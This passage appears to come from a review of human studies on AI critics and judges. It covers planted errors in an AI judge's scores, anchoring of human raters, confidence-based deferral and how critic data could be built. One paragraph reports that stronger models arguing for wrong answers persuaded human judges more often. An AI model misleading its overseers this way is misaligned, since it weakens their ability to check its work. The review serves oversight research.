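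The group with the lists was right 73% of the time and the other group 74%. Since GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, both groups would have done slightly better by accepting all of them. In both groups, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. GPT-4 is long out of date, but people probably still tend to favour an answer they have already seen.

In a second experiment, people chatted with an even older model before choosing between two answers. Some of them first read the model's arguments for both sides. Reading these arguments didn't make people more accurate overall, but it did when the model's own answer was wrong.

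### When the critique is wrong

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested whether people would notice errors planted in a critic's output. Twelve people with teaching experience scored videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI judge's scores and comments and could revise their own scores. For 26 of the items, the researchers had changed the AI's score by at least two points.

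The experts disputed 51% of the planted scores that were too high but only 40% of those that were too low, even though the instructions said that the AI could be wrong. They also disputed 10% of the AI's correct scores.

Experts who let a false score pass did not usually adopt it. They revised only 21% of their ratings on the items with planted errors, and 17% of those revisions moved towards the false score. On items without planted errors, their average distance from the reference score fell from 0.87 to 0.73 after they saw the AI's comments. The study had no group that rated the videos twice without the AI, so some of that improvement could have come from the repeat rating itself.

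The AI's comments were sometimes clearly useful. In a biology video, the narrator said that DNA is copied in the wrong phase of the cell cycle. The AI flagged the error, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation.

A critique can also narrow the range of opinions. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI critique of a conference paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One paper is far too little to establish an effect, but ratings would likely cluster this way if the critique anchored its readers.

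In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), human graders received a model's summary of possible problems in each proof. The researchers sensibly told the model not to give a verdict. To check for bias, they also compared how often the graders agreed with the model before and after introducing the summaries.

Another approach is to ask people only when the model is unsure. Jain and colleagues accepted their fact-checking model's rating when the model was confident and otherwise used a majority vote of people who could see its search results and quotations. This was 91.3% accurate, compared with 87.7% for the model alone. When Xu and colleagues divided the work similarly on a wider range of tasks, without giving people any help, accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.3%. Their model, GPT-5 mini, was often as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was a poor guide to when people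 should decide.

### The missing experiment

None of these human studies gave the same critic different amounts of compute or compared a critic before and after critic training, so it is unclear whether a critic that does better on benchmarks makes its readers more accurate. Such a critic should help by being right more often, but its remaining false complaints could become more convincing. Recchia and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model argued for the wrong answer half the time. Stronger models persuaded the judges more often whichever side they argued, which made the judges less accurate.

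A proper test would need sound answers, to measure the harm from false complaints. It would also need flawed answers with a description of each flaw, so that right verdicts for wrong reasons don't count as successes. FindTheFlaws supplies this kind of data. Besides the medical questions and Python programs mentioned earlier, it covers science, mathematics, law and Lojban, and in some of its datasets experts labelled every sentence of a solution. On its graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at judging whether a solution was flawed, but worse at identifying the error.

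Such data are expensive to produce. Of the 319 medical solutions that Recchia and colleagues collected, the experts considered only 222 reliable enough to use. The best models in the study, all from 2025 or earlier, matched or beat the human experts on most datasets, so a study of current critics would need harder problems with equally detailed annotations.
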